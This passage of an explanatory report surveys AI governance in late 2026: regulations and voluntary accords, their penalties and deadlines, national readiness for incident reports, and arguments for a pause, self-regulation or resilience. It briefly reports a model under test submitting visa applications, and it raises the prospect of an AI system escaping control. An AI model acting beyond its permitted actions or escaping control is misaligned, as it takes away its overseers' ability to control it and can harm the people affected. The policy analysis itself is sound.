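An AI scheme could draw a similar line by protecting a company that reports a fault it did not know about, but still punishing one that had read a clear warning and released the model anyway. This would encourage companies to report unforeseen dangers and some negligence without excusing recklessness. The line would be hard to apply if executives learned to avoid written warnings, so investigators would also need to ask whether the company had deliberately avoided looking for dangers.

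### Rules and promises in late 2026

Governments have begun to require some of these tools, mostly transparency and incident reporting.

| Measure | Binding? | Main demands on developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models and report serious incidents | Duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers in August 2026 |
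| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | Monitor models, hire outside auditors and report to a board committee | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
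| Manchester Compact | No, a proposal | Keep humans in control, disclose risks and accept independent checks | Britain hopes to agree it during its G20 presidency in 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The European Union can fine one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its law. By December 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed it, but Meta had not. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say in detail how the new laws would affect companies' practices or the actual risks.

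The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump opposes one and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

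The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor reported on any of them.

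The administration has also begun to ask for incident reports. Its AI task force took its first action in October, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the account of that incident to a State Department spokesman. The task force told laboratories to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning may persuade careless companies to take reporting seriously, but without protection for those who report promptly, it may also frighten some into saying nothing.

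Few countries are ready to handle such reports. Qiao and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing systems and checking that companies complied. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and the same was true of restricting what an AI system may do and controlling how companies deploy it. A government could therefore learn of a dangerous system and still lack a practised way to contain it. The sample was not meant to represent every country, and governments may have unpublished arrangements.

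Britain has proposed the Manchester Compact partly to close such gaps. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The first three mainly address incompetence, and the fourth includes misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Other governments have not yet agreed to the compact, and it would still need deadlines and a way to verify compliance.

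### Pause, self-regulation or resilience

Some campaigners think these measures are too weak and want to slow or pause development. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This gives the campaigners a strong argument, because if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, an audit can confirm that a company followed its procedures but not that they are adequate.

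A pause would help with all three kinds of incompetence, since researchers would have time to find unseen dangers, careless companies could catch up with good practice, and reckless ones would have to stop. But it would delay the benefits of AI. Judging by the race model, a pause would have to bind every leading developer, or the most reckless ones might take the lead. Governments would need a way to detect secret training, and would have to decide what evidence would justify ending the pause.

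Others would leave safety largely to developers. They argue that the companies understand their systems best and can change their rules faster than a legislature. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that innovation and safety do not conflict, according to Duball. Self-regulation can protect against unseen risk and negligence, because most developers want to avoid a catastrophe and have the expertise to look for dangers. It offers little protection from recklessness, since the company that wants to take the risk also decides whether to allow it. Bengio and colleagues cited a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race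 would reduce the risks.

Others think that AI may keep improving quickly and transform society, but that its effects will spread more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and prepare society to withstand AI failures, and they put less weight on a pause or on developers' promises.

Unlike tools designed for one cause, resilience can protect against several. A hospital that can work without its computers is better protected from a criminal's attack, a company's faulty update and a solar storm. Governments can also build resilience without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become. However, it does less to prevent a catastrophe from starting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advised spending substantially on prevention, response and resilience in most cases.

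The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much warning people would get and whether they could recover. A pause might do more harm than good if AI failures grow gradually and remain repairable. But if a system could escape control suddenly, backup power and well-run hospitals would not be enough. Existing evidence does not settle which is more likely, though audits and near-miss reports could supply some of what is missing.
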